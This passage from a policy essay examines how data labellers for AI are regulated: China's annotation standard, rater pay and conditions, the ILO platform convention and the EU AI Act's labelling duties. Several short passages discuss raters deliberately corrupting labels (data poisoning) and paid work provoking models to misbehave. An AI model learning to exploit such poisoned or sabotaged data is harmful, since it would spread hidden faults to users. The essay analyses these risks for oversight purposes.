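The "T" in GB/T marks a standard as recommended. The binding rule behind it is Article 8 of China's 2023 regulation on generative AI (in English as AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). It requires companies that use human annotators to write clear labelling rules, assess label quality, spot-check the labels' accuracy and give annotators the necessary training. It does not mention an examination, separate reviewers or voiding batches.

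These duties apply only to companies that provide AI services to the public in mainland China. Under Article 19, a company must explain its labelling rules to inspectors when required. Where no other law sets a penalty, Article 21 lets regulators issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses to comply or the case is serious.

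The standard may still be hard to ignore. SESEC's *Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Security Standards in China* (2024), a report by a European project that follows Chinese standards, matched the annotation standard to Article 8 and judged that standards of this kind were "highly likely" to become mandatory. Some services, mainly those that could influence public opinion, must also file with the authorities, and the companion standard supports that process. It repeats the requirements for training, an examination and separate reviewers. Assessors following it check at least ten sets of task records to confirm that different people did the labelling and the reviewing. More than 700 generative AI products had completed filing by December 2025, according to Xinhua's *Over 700 generative AI large model products complete filing in China* (2025). But CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce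 the companion standard's stricter measures in such a competitive industry.

Much of the enforcement in 2026 concerned matters other than the labelling of training data. In April the internet regulator penalised CapCut and two other apps under several rules, including the 2023 regulation. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) reports that the offence was failing to mark AI-generated content for viewers.

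A four-month campaign that began at the end of April came somewhat closer. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reported that the campaign covered large models' registration and safety reviews, and MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) lists data poisoning among its new targets. By July the authorities had removed nine open-source datasets and thousands of AI products, according to MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026). In September the regulator said that Doubao, Qwen and other chatbot services had tightened their review of training content, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), which could equally mean better-trained raters or better filters.

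The most direct evidence came on 6 December 2026, when the cybersecurity bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security published the results of that year's inspections. Inspectors found that an unnamed leading model developer had failed to control the qualifications and training of outsourced labelling workers, according to Сизов (2026), in *Китайська поліція виявила проблеми з даними штучного інтелекту*. The police criticised the developer even though the workers were outsourced, but Сизов mentions no penalty.

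*China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* (Faisal, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the companies inspected had problems with sourcing, labelling or using training data. That figure is not much use for judging raters, because it combines three kinds of problem and the bureau did not say how many companies were inspected. A firm with excellent raters could count towards it for taking text from the web without permission.

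The bureau also complained of companies that buy security equipment and never switch it on, or announce policies and never follow them. It warned that filing does not prove safety, and that a policy a company cannot show it carried out may count as evidence of poor management, according to 每日经济新闻's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026). Police can follow an inspection with a demand for corrections, a formal notice or a penalty under rules that took effect on 1 October, summarised in 新华网's *公安部发布《公安机关网络空间安全监督检查办法》* (2026). A developer that has adopted the annotation standard therefore has good reason to keep real examination records. Those records would still not show that examined raters produce better labels, and neither the standard nor the reported inspection results compare the labels of examined and unexamined raters.

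### Vetting and access to secrets

Governments already vet some of the people who label data for them. In the United States, someone who labels classified images needs a security clearance, like anyone else with access to classified material. The requirement depends on what workers can see, so it would apply even if their labels never affected a model. This practice shows that a client can insist on vetted raters for a sensitive contract, but not that labelling is dangerous enough to justify vetting everyone who does it.

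Commercial work sometimes involves comparable access. A Project Lily contractor may read a stranger's account of an illness or a divorce, so a developer could reasonably want to know more about that contractor than about a rater who compares two answers to an invented prompt. GB/T 45674 protects confidentiality mainly by controlling the workplace. Labelling centres must have separate areas that unauthorised people cannot enter, and raters elsewhere must use secure devices and connections. The standard also recommends storing safety annotations separately.

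Vetting raters can prevent only leaks that raters cause or enable. A security breach at the vendor Mercor led Meta to suspend its work with the company in the spring of 2026. Background checks on raters would help with such a breach only if a rater had let the intruder in or stolen the data. Better security for the vendor's systems would protect against outsiders regardless of how trustworthy the raters were.

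The leak of the Project Lily documents that Cox obtained looks more like one person's act, since somebody with access presumably passed them on. But a conventional background check looks for false identities, criminal records, debts or links to hostile groups, and a contractor who talks to a journalist may have none of these. ChatGPT users also learned from the leak that strangers might be reading their conversations, which many would want to know.

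The best argument for vetting is the risk of deliberate sabotage. A competent saboteur would pass the Chinese examination, follow the rules on most items and corrupt only a few. An independent reviewer might catch some of these, and anyone who later became suspicious could check the logs. A background check might keep out a person with a known record or a false identity, but not someone with a clean history who is bribed later. Nuclear plants guard against that by continuing to observe staff and repeating the checks, which would be difficult with part-time contractors who work from home and may stay for only one project.

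A simple identity check is easier to defend than a criminal or credit check. It intrudes much less on privacy, and confirming who holds each account would make examinations and logs more reliable. An examination is of little use if a different person logs in to do the work, and an account name in a log doesn't identify who did the work if several people share the account.

The case for individual duties is much stronger for some raters than for others. People who write scoring guides or approve safety annotations can introduce or miss many errors at once, so examining them is worthwhile even though the benefits are unproven. Fuller vetting makes most sense for people who handle private conversations or secret material. A rater comparing two recipes needs clear instructions and perhaps a short test, but does not need the psychological assessment required of nuclear plant workers.

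## The case for protecting raters as workers

Unions and labour researchers complain that raters already sit tests, work against timers and lose their accounts without explanation, but have few of the rights that usually come with that much control. More policing would fall on people who can barely contest the controls they already face. This objection is inferred from the groups' findings, since none of them appears to have taken a position on safety-critical status by name. Their demands are mostly about pay, reasons for suspensions, mental health care and freedom to organise.

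An examination like China's could easily leave raters worse off. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the campaign group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union that organises at Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports a survey of 160 US data workers. In it, 53% said they were not paid for time spent on tests to qualify for jobs. If a law required four hours of training and examination every quarter and vendors did not pay for it, a rater on the survey's median wage of $15 an hour would give up time worth $240 a year, or about 1% of median annual earnings. That may be tolerable with one vendor, but a rater who worked for five would lose five times as much unless the vendors accepted one another's results.

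### Pay, waiting and training

The US survey ran from April to July 2025, and the researchers also interviewed 15 respondents. The median respondent had 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year in pay. A quarter relied on public assistance, mainly for food and health care.

Much of the time people spend at their computers is unpaid. Two-thirds of respondents waited at least three hours a week for tasks to appear, and 26% waited more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for that time. Eight unpaid hours on top of 29 paid ones would cut effective pay from $15 an hour to less than $12, below Missouri's $13.75 minimum wage at the time. Of the 22 people who had worked out their real hourly pay, 73% believed it had fallen below the minimum wage for some period. Unpaid training was more common among independent contractors (56%) than among full-time employees (10%).

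Pay varies widely elsewhere. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP published in Dawn, quotes Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Colombia who works for five platforms. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes Brazilians who checked posts and advertisements for Meta through the vendor Appen.

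| Workers | Reported pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Remotasks labellers | About 1 cent for tasks that can take hours | Dawn |
| Fuentes, in Colombia | 5 to 25 cents a task | Dawn |
| Data workers in Brazil | Under $2 an hour on average | Dias |
| Fact-checkers in Brazil | $3.50 for a completed hour of 40 posts | Dias |
| US data workers | $15 an hour (median) | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Specialists on Outlier | $30 to $50 an hour | Dawn |

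These figures are only roughly comparable, because a rate per task means little without the time each task takes, Fuentes is one person, and $3.50 buys more in Brazil than in the United States. But country affects pay even for identical work. Dias found a project that paid Americans $25, Brazilians $9, and Indians, Filipinos and Mexicans $7 to photograph and film their own identity documents.

Scale AI, which owns both Remotasks and Outlier, told AFP that its hourly rates are at least the minimum wage wherever it operates. This claim is hard to reconcile with pay of one cent for hours of work, unless such tasks are very unusual. Records of all the hours people work, including unpaid ones, would show whether the claim is true.

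### Losing access to work

In the US survey, 31% of respondents said a company had suspended them, and 88% of those went unpaid while suspended. One former Outlier worker logged in and found a notice of suspension for breaking "community guidelines", then wrote to the support team and received what looked like an automated template. Three months later, a manager who liked the person's work got the account restored. The worker concluded that software had flagged the account and that nobody had checked the flag, which is plausible but unproven.

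Vendors have a reason to say little, since a detailed explanation could teach cheats how to avoid detection. Krista Pawloski, an Amazon Mechanical Turk worker, told the researchers that platforms give this reason, but objected that "you don't punish the good people to punish the bad people". Even workers in good standing often don't know how they keep it. Only 14% of respondents found the performance measures completely clear.

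Workers can also lose their accounts without being accused of anything. In March 2024, Remotasks decided to close thousands of workers' accounts in African countries. Mophat Okinyi studied the decision as part of the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers research their own workplaces.

These cases are the best support for the claim that policing could make things worse. A background check or an examination gives a vendor another ground for removing a rater, and most raters have nothing like nuclear workers' right to be given reasons and an impartial review. A vetting rule would add to the problem Pawloski describes unless it came with a right of review, in which case it might leave raters better off than they are now.

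### Disturbing material

Some raters spend their days viewing violent or sexual material, because a model cannot learn to recognise or refuse it without examples. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, told AFP that labellers zoom in on dead people's wounds to outline them, to train a model to write autopsy reports. Kanyugi said the work came with no mental health support.

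In the US survey, 70% of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most could opt out or move to another project, but 11% said they would lose their job if they refused to sign. A worker at the vendor Telus, who had watched videos of people dying and animals being tortured, said opting out might leave them with no tasks. Employers offered no mental health support to 62% of respondents, and only 1% had a time limit on sensitive work.

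Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* reports worse conditions in Ghana, where a former content moderator read up to 700 sexually explicit or violent texts a day, or one every 41 seconds over an eight-hour shift. Moderators decide what stays on a social media platform rather than rate a model's answers, so figures about them do not carry over directly to raters. But outsourcing firms such as Sama have done both kinds of work, and some of the material is similar.

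Scale AI says it warns workers about sensitive topics in advance, lets them abandon a task at any time, and provides mental health resources and an anonymous hotline. But abandoning a task can mean losing pay. A former Outlier worker described a project that gave people two hours to provoke a model into misbehaving and paid nothing if they ran out of time. Someone who stopped after 90 minutes because the conversation had become unbearable would presumably not have been paid for that work.

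Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer at Accenture who works on Google projects, suggested that companies limit people's time in such roles to between six months and a year, then move them to other work at the same pay. Safety-critical status could protect raters as well as police them if it included a duty, modelled on the railways' fatigue rules, to limit their exposure to this material.

### How far the evidence generalises

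The 160 Americans were not a random sample, so the usual margin of error, about seven percentage points, doesn't capture all the uncertainty in the 31% suspension figure. The researchers tested the questionnaire on union members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through worker networks. People with grievances were probably more likely to answer, which would make suspension look more common than it is. But people who had lost their accounts and left the industry were harder to reach, which would have the opposite effect.

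The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize, so the survey provides little evidence about the doctors and lawyers whom Mercor recruits. Fewer than 40 respondents were independent contractors. The survey is good evidence that unpaid waiting and unexplained suspensions occur at several large vendors, but weak evidence of how common they are nationally.

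Fairwork, a research project at the Oxford Internet Institute, covers more countries. According to HRreview, only four of the 16 online work platforms that Fairwork rated in 2025 could show that workers consistently earned the local minimum wage after costs. The other 12 do not necessarily underpay, since some may not have supplied the evidence. Fairwork also surveyed more than 750 workers, of whom 31% had gone unpaid for some work and 38% had received money late. The sample spanned 100 countries, with about eight workers per country, which is too few to compare countries.

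Fairwork also rates outsourcing companies. *Who Powers AI?* (Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues, 2025) examined Humans in the Loop, a Bulgarian social enterprise that hires refugees and other displaced people to label data. When the fieldwork began in 2024, the company had no reliable way to monitor conditions at its subcontractors. It made 14 changes during the research and ended with a score of six out of ten. Voluntary pressure can evidently work on a company that wants a reputation for fairness and lets researchers in, but the typical vendor may do neither.

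The same study identified 116 outsourcing firms that do data work or content moderation. About 80% delivered their services entirely from the Global South, and India was the most common location. *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), published by Germany's development agency, GIZ, describes short-term or "micro" contracts, missing written terms and a lack of coverage under national labour law among workers in Asia and Africa.

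Qualitative research explains how these conditions arise better than surveys do. The Data Workers' Inquiry presents studies by 19 workers in Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany. These workers can reach colleagues and describe practices that outsiders rarely see, but a rate of non-payment cannot be calculated from 19 projects on different subjects.

Julián Posada's book *Platform Extractivism*, published in October 2026, follows Venezuelans who turned to data work as their economy collapsed. In the interview *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026), Posada recalls that a colleague's analysis of web traffic first revealed how many visitors to data work platforms came from Venezuela. Posada argues in the book that platforms profit from such crises because people with no other income accept terms that others would refuse. He began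 collecting data in 2020, during the pandemic and before ChatGPT, so the Venezuelan case better illustrates how bad conditions can become than what the average rater experiences in 2026. But he also argues that similar gig terms are now reaching doctors and lawyers.

### Flexibility and expert pay

Many raters like the work. In the US survey, 34% of respondents reported a disability, and several interviewees said that illness or caring for relatives ruled out a conventional job. One caught COVID three times while working on a campus, with worse lasting symptoms each time, and returned to online work. A mother in Pennsylvania rates content while her daughter plays and naps. Many respondents wanted to stay if pay and conditions improved.

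Vendors also emphasise flexibility. Scale AI told SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that researches multinational companies, that contractors choose when and how much they work. But employees can have flexibility too. About four in five survey respondents were employees, and many of them also worked from home.

The pay figures complicate the case against contracting, because turning every contractor into a part-time employee would not necessarily raise anyone's pay. Independent contractors in the survey earned a median of about $20.50 an hour, compared with $14.60 for part-time employees. The real gap is smaller, since contractors pay for their own insurance and more of their own taxes, and they do more unpaid training.

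Advisor Perspectives reported in 2026 that some AI gig workers make $1,000 an hour. A surgeon who checks a few answers in the evening for even $50 an hour has little need of a minimum wage. But the surgeon may still want to be paid for completed work and to get an explanation if they lose their account, which suggests that those two rights should cover every rater, whatever happens to wage rules.

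### Who carries the risk

SOMO's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026) looks for the cause of these conditions in the relationship between technology companies and their suppliers. Tech Policy Press' *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* reports that SOMO counted almost 500 companies that collect or label data for AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 of them.

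According to Dias's summary of the study, one technology company can account for 48% of a vendor's profits, while technology companies spread their work across many vendors (Amazon uses 18). A vendor that raises wages therefore risks losing a customer it cannot replace. Dias gives the example of Google, which ended its contract with Appen after US data workers demanded a rise from $10 to $14 an hour. The order of events does not prove that the demand was the reason.

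SOMO concludes that workers bear the consequences when customers force prices down or cancel contracts abruptly. Amazon replied that it works with suppliers to strengthen protections for workers. Appen said it had introduced fair pay rates in 2025 and offers counselling. In the replies Dias quotes, neither company addresses what happens to workers when a big customer leaves.

Contracts can also shift legal risk onto workers. HRreview reports that more than half of the platforms Fairwork rated had terms that weakened workers' rights, including extensive liability clauses. ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' terms, quotes a clause from Scale AI's website terms that requires users to cover Scale's losses from third-party claims arising from their misuse of the site or breach of the terms. A rater's own contract may be different.

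Such clauses would matter much more if a new law made raters personally liable for harmful labels. A developer facing a large claim might try to recover the money from a vendor, and the vendor from the rater. A rater earning $22,620 a year could not pay the claim, so personal liability would ruin the rater without compensating the victim.

Kenya may do the opposite of what unions want. Fairwork (2025) noted in its report on Sama that parliament was considering a bill that could limit outsourcing firms' liability for labour and human rights violations. If it passed and workers there still could not sue developers, they might have nobody to sue.

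### Lawsuits over status and psychological harm

Raters in the United States have sued mainly over misclassification, which means treating an employee as an independent contractor. US contractors have no right to a minimum wage, overtime or compensation for work injuries. *Scale AI under fire in suit filed by former worker* describes a complaint by Steve McKinney, who worked through Outlier until June 2024 and sued in a California court that December. He alleged that an algorithm assigned the tasks, that the company cut or refused payment when a project exceeded its time limit, and that it paid nothing for reading project guidelines.

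If a court agreed that such workers were employees, their unpaid hours could violate wage law. Scale's control over their tasks and time would support their claim, though their freedom to choose when to log in would weaken it.

Other workers have sued Scale over psychological harm. AFP reported in October 2025 that plaintiffs said they had to talk with a chatbot about how to commit suicide or poison someone, without adequate safeguards. Scale declined to comment on the cases. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether Scale's raters are employees or whether its safeguards were adequate. Clarkson Law Firm invites annotators who think a company misclassified them to contact it, which indicates that lawyers think these claims could make money, but isn't evidence that judges will accept them.

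Content moderators have also taken legal action against Meta, in countries including Spain, Kenya and Ghana, over working conditions and alleged psychological harm. The clearest wins for platform workers have come in transport and delivery. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Glovo's couriers were employees, and that the authorities now want about €450 million from the company in contributions and fines. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to dismiss drivers. A courier and a delivery app operate in the same city, but a rater in Nairobi may work for a platform in California on behalf of an undisclosed customer, which makes it much harder to decide whom to sue and where.

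### The new international convention

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, adopted its first treaty on platform work, the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (Convention No. 193), on 12 June 2026. The treaty covers both employees and self-employed people. It defines a digital labour platform as a person or company that uses digital technology and automated decision-making to organise or facilitate paid work at a customer's request, whether online or in a particular place.

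Outlier, Remotasks and Mechanical Turk seem to fit this definition, and Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the fields the convention covers. De Stefano (2026), a scholar who advised the workers' side in the negotiations, writes in the legal analysis *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* that a site that only lists jobs would fall outside the definition. An outsourcing firm such as Sama, which employs its own staff, is harder to classify. It might count as a platform if automated systems organise its work, or as an intermediary if it supplies workers to another company's platform.

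A developer that only buys labels is neither a platform nor an intermediary, the only parties that share responsibility for compliance under the Convention. The Convention calls this customer the "recipient or requestor" and gives it no duties. Governments may also exclude limited categories of platforms or workers where "special problems of a substantial nature arise", after consulting employers and unions.

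For raters' main complaints, the Convention offers something in each case but often stops short of what unions want.

| Complaint | What governments must ensure | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Low pay | At least the minimum wage, where one exists, for employees | They need only consider extending it to the self-employed |
| Missing pay | Full and timely payment of whatever law or contract makes due | No rule that waiting or training counts as paid time |
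| Suspension | Written reasons and, as appropriate, a review of automated decisions, on request | Outright ban only on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds |
| Disturbing material | Measures to prevent work-related illness, and a right to leave serious and imminent danger | Slow psychological harm may not count as imminent |

The suspended Outlier worker would have gained the most. If software made the decision, the worker could have demanded a written explanation and a review without unreasonable delay. The platform would also have needed "appropriate human involvement", and a template email would probably not have been enough.

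De Stefano argues that the right to leave a dangerous work situation should protect online workers from harmful content. That is a generous reading of a clause about imminent danger to life or health. The general duty to prevent occupational disease looks like a better basis for limits on exposure, since trauma usually builds over weeks.

Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193* notes that the Convention neither bans self-employment nor prescribes an employment status. Governments must make sure that status follows the facts of the work, so a contract that calls someone self-employed is not enough to make them so. But governments do not have to presume that anyone is an employee.

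The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, but no country appears to have ratified the Convention by early December 2026. *Mauritius*, by the global building workers' union federation BWI, reports that unions in Mauritius were still pressing the labour minister to ratify it in September. The treaty takes effect a year after two countries have registered their ratifications, so it cannot bind anyone before December 2027. Even then, each government will apply it only to platforms that operate in its territory and people who work there. India's decision may matter more for data work than almost any other country's, and Jaiman and Garg (2026) report in *ILO'S Convention For Platform Workers* that India abstained.

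### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union adopted stronger rules in 2024. Simet and Bacciarelli explain that the Platform Work Directive requires national law to presume that a person is an employee if the platform controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. California law already has a similar presumption, but McKinney still had to sue there, so a presumption alone may not spare workers a lawsuit. The European Commission estimates that companies wrongly classify one in five platform workers as independent contractors.

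The directive also restricts management by software. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems evaluate them, and only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone. Workers can contest decisions that affect their conditions, and platforms must consult workers' representatives before changing the systems. Platforms must also give workers a private channel to talk and organise, which would be a real change for raters. Appen's terms, as Dias quotes them, prohibit workers from discussing confidential information in groups outside the company's own channels.

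Most of this is not yet national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). About ten more countries had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch, who want faster action, counted eight countries that had not published a draft, including Germany and Denmark. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) adds that unions fear some governments will use the process to weaken existing protections.

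The Commission can take governments that are late to implement the directive to the EU's Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 over a different directive. Such cases take years, and in the meantime a rater in Berlin has little more protection than before. Even when every member state complies, raters in Nairobi or Manila will probably gain nothing directly, because the directive covers platform work done in the EU.

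The directive would also constrain nuclear-style vetting of raters. Haász notes that it bars platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state. A European law that required labelling platforms to assess raters psychologically would probably need an exception.

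## The case for placing the duty on developers and vendors

One view is that the law should regulate how companies make and check labels, and hold those companies responsible for the result. Better pay and fairer suspensions for raters would not settle who is responsible for a bad label once it has affected a model. Nobody appears to have set out this view in full, but the EU comes close. The AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, places duties over labelling on companies and not on raters.

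### Knowledge, control and money

A developer writes the labelling rules, chooses how many people judge each item, receives all the labels and can test the finished model, while a rater sees one item at a time. This difference matters most when a fault shows up only across many labels. Suppose raters choose the more flattering answer 60% of the time in comparisons where careful judges would split evenly. Someone who rates 20 pairs will pick the flattering answer about 12 times, but a careful judge would reach 12 or more by chance about a quarter of the time. A developer that checked 10,000 of these comparisons would see about 6,000 flattering choices, when chance would rarely produce more than 5,100, so it would easily detect a problem that no individual rater could notice.

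The people who commission labels do not always accept that responsibility. Rothschild and colleagues argue that commissioners set the conditions of the work and then mention workers mainly to blame them for bad data. The researchers also found that the tests commissioners use to select good workers often fail basic standards of measurement. If a vendor's entry test selects the wrong people, punishing them will not fix it.

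Liability also works better when it falls on someone who can pay. Few raters could compensate the victim of a serious accident, but a large developer usually could. Under ordinary negligence law, though, the developer may not be liable for a rater's carelessness. Employers are generally liable for the carelessness of their employees but much less often for that of independent contractors, and many raters are contractors. A duty placed on whoever controls the work, like the one in British railway law, would avoid that problem.

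Product liability law is another way to place responsibility on developers and vendors. A revised EU directive extends liability without proof of negligence to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective AI product would still have to prove the defect, the damage and that one caused the other, although courts may presume some of this in technically complex cases. They would not have to identify the rater whose label contributed to the defect.

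Vendors would keep a share of the duty because they recruit the raters, run the first checks and often set the pay. In *Human Layer of AI*, Runyon (2025) reports advice from Keri Lloyd of the human rights consultancy Article One Advisors that buyers of data work should trace every layer of subcontracting, document how suppliers two and three tiers down protect workers, and check whether their own deadlines and payment terms cause harm. Lloyd also advises buyers to share responsibility in their contracts and budget for part of the cost of audits. Lloyd's concern is human rights, with data quality as a further benefit, but tracing subcontractors helps with both. A developer can't find out who trained the people who labelled a batch if it doesn't know which firm produced it.

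Raters would still be subject to control under this approach, because a developer facing a large fine would probably demand more tests and closer monitoring of them. But if the tests turned out to be useless, the company would be at fault, and a regulator could ask it to justify the tests.

### Labelling rules for high-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act's most detailed labelling duties apply to "high-risk" systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note on the 2026 amendment by the law firm Cuatrecasas, these include stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules. Having millions of users does not by itself make a general chatbot high-risk. The duties fall mainly on the "provider", the company that develops a system, or has it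 developed, and sells it under its own name.

A company might sell software for ranking job applicants, trained on 50,000 old applications that contractors had marked as strong or weak. The European Commission's *Article 10*, an online copy of the amended provision, lists annotation and labelling among the steps the company's data governance must cover. The company must also state its assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. That could be hard, because "strong" may record a contractor's impression of a CV rather than how well anyone did the job. The company must also look for biases likely to cause unlawful discrimination and take suitable measures against them.

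Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible", which allows some wrong labels. It doesn't set a maximum error rate, a minimum number of annotators per item or any required training for annotators. China's annotation standard, which includes an examination and separate reviewers, is much more specific. But Article 10 covers test data even for systems that don't use machine learning, so a company can't ignore labelling errors just because it never trained a model on the data.

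The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the company's technical documentation to cover "labelling procedures" where relevant, along with the data's origin and how the company selected and cleaned it. The documentation must also include test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. This is a little like the release signature in aircraft maintenance, but the signer vouches for a test of the system, and nobody has to sign for the labels.

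The European Commission's *Article 17* requires a provider to have a quality management system with written procedures for data labelling, a way of keeping records, and an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. It is the clearest legal example of placing the duty on the organisation. An investigator should be able to trace a labelling failure to whoever was responsible for the procedure, even if a subcontractor's worker made the error. Smaller companies may use simpler systems, provided they still protect people to the standard the Act requires.

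The European Commission's *Article 15* requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data, known as data poisoning. It is not certain that this covers a dishonest rater, because the paragraph opens with attacks by "unauthorised third parties" and the vendor has authorised the rater to label the data. But the later sentence on poisoning has no such limit, and nobody authorised the rater to reverse labels on purpose. Article 15 therefore probably covers sabotage by insiders, though a court could disagree.

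No company has to comply with these four provisions yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendment, in force since July, moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. AI inside regulated products has until 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Systems already on sale by the relevant date will be largely exempt unless their makers change the design significantly. It will therefore take some years to find out whether the labelling duties improve labels.

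### General-purpose models: what developers must disclose

Most of the raters described in earlier sections work on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models come under a separate part of the Act, which has lighter requirements for data labelling. That part has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) contains a documentation form with an item on the "methods and resources used to annotate data".

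The recommended length for that item is 300 words, which must also cover how the developer obtained and selected its data and generated any synthetic data. A developer with dozens of labelling projects in several countries could give each only a few words. The sample answer for another item, on the training process, describes training a model for ten epochs (passes through the data) on a dataset of human preferences, but does not mention the people who expressed those preferences.

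Only regulators can ask to see the annotation item. They must give a legal basis and a purpose, ask for no more than they strictly need, and keep the answers confidential. Developers who sign the Code must keep each version for ten years after the model goes on the market, so an investigator in 2034 could find out how a developer described its labelling in 2026, although a 300-word description will not show which annotators labelled which data.

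Companies that build on a model do not automatically receive the annotation item. If the job-ranking company had built its software on a general-purpose model, it could document its own 50,000 labels but perhaps not the work of the raters who shaped that model. It could ask the developer for information it needed to comply with the Act, and a signatory should normally reply within 14 days, subject to trade secrets. It is uncertain whether details about raters would count as necessary. Many open-source models are also exempt from the documentation duties, though the most powerful ones are not.

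The public learns even less. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) places human labelling in a section called "Other sources of data", together with material such as digitised paper documents. The developer ticks yes or no and adds a description if the answer is yes. The template sets no minimum length and does not require developers to give the number of raters, their countries, their training or the vendor's name. AI feedback goes in a different section, so a reader may be able to tell whether a developer used human ratings, a model's ratings or both, but not how much of each.

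### Security duties for the most powerful models

Article 55 adds duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models adequately. The article does not mention raters. The Code's chapter on safety and security, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, is more detailed for companies that sign it and mentions labelling in three places.

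Signatories to the Code must run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to a model's unreleased parameters, the numbers that make up the trained network. A contractor who rates answers through a dashboard has no such access and would normally be exempt. But signatories must also check their training data for signs of tampering, whoever produced it. Developers therefore vet the people who could steal or alter a model directly and check the work of everyone else, though the Code does not specify how thorough the check for tampering must be.

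The third place concerns the people who test a finished model. They should have suitable expertise, which the Code suggests they could show with a doctorate or three years of relevant work. If people label test results, the developer could hide from them which model gave which answer, or report how often the labellers agreed. The Code has no equivalent for the people whose labels train the model. This may be because good testing can still catch a fault caused by bad training labels, but a bad test can hide a dangerous fault just before release.

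Incident reports could also reveal problems in labelling. A signatory whose model contributes to someone's death must send an initial report within ten days of learning of the model's involvement. It must later report its analysis of the root cause, including the factors behind the harmful output. A developer that traced the problem to a bad scoring guide would presumably have to include that. If the cause lay in scattered preference labels, the developer might be unable to identify it.

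### What campaigners asked for and what the EU adopted

The idea that developers should disclose how they gather human feedback is older than these rules. In a 2023 survey of the weaknesses of RLHF, Casper and colleagues proposed that developers report how they chose and trained raters, how they selected examples for rating, what kind of feedback they collected, and how they checked its quality and consistency. Developers had few legal duties of this kind at the time.

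Campaigners tried to get similar details into the EU's public summary. Open Future, a digital policy group, wrote a model template with the Mozilla Foundation and introduced it in *Towards Robust Training Data Transparency*. The updated version (Open Future, 2024) included annotation methods, the criteria for recruiting annotators and checks on their reliability. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, concentrated on the Code. In its submissions, it asked developers to give the full legal name of every organisation that annotated data for them. In *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency*, the ODI welcomed the mention of annotation in the final Code but wanted more information about the workers, and wanted the public to see it.

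| Information about human labelling | Who proposed disclosing it | What EU rules for general-purpose models require |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of annotation | Casper and colleagues, Open Future | A short account in the Code's form, for regulators on request |
| How developers chose raters | Casper and colleagues, Open Future | Nothing specific |
| Reliability or agreement between raters | Casper and colleagues, Open Future | Nothing specific for training data |
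| Names of labelling vendors | ODI | Nothing specific |
| Details of the workers' role | ODI | Nothing specific |

The EU therefore adopted the general idea but few of the details, partly for reasons of secrecy. According to its notice on the template, the Commission wanted to protect the precise way developers curate data and train their models. Rivals might learn something from a detailed scoring guide, but it is harder to see what they would gain from knowing how often two raters agreed.

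### Medical devices and vehicles

Medical regulators have dealt with labelling for longer, because software that reads scans learns from clinicians' markings and is then tested against them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls the best available answer for each case the "reference standard". For software meant to find tumours, this might be a biopsy result or the joint opinion of several radiologists.

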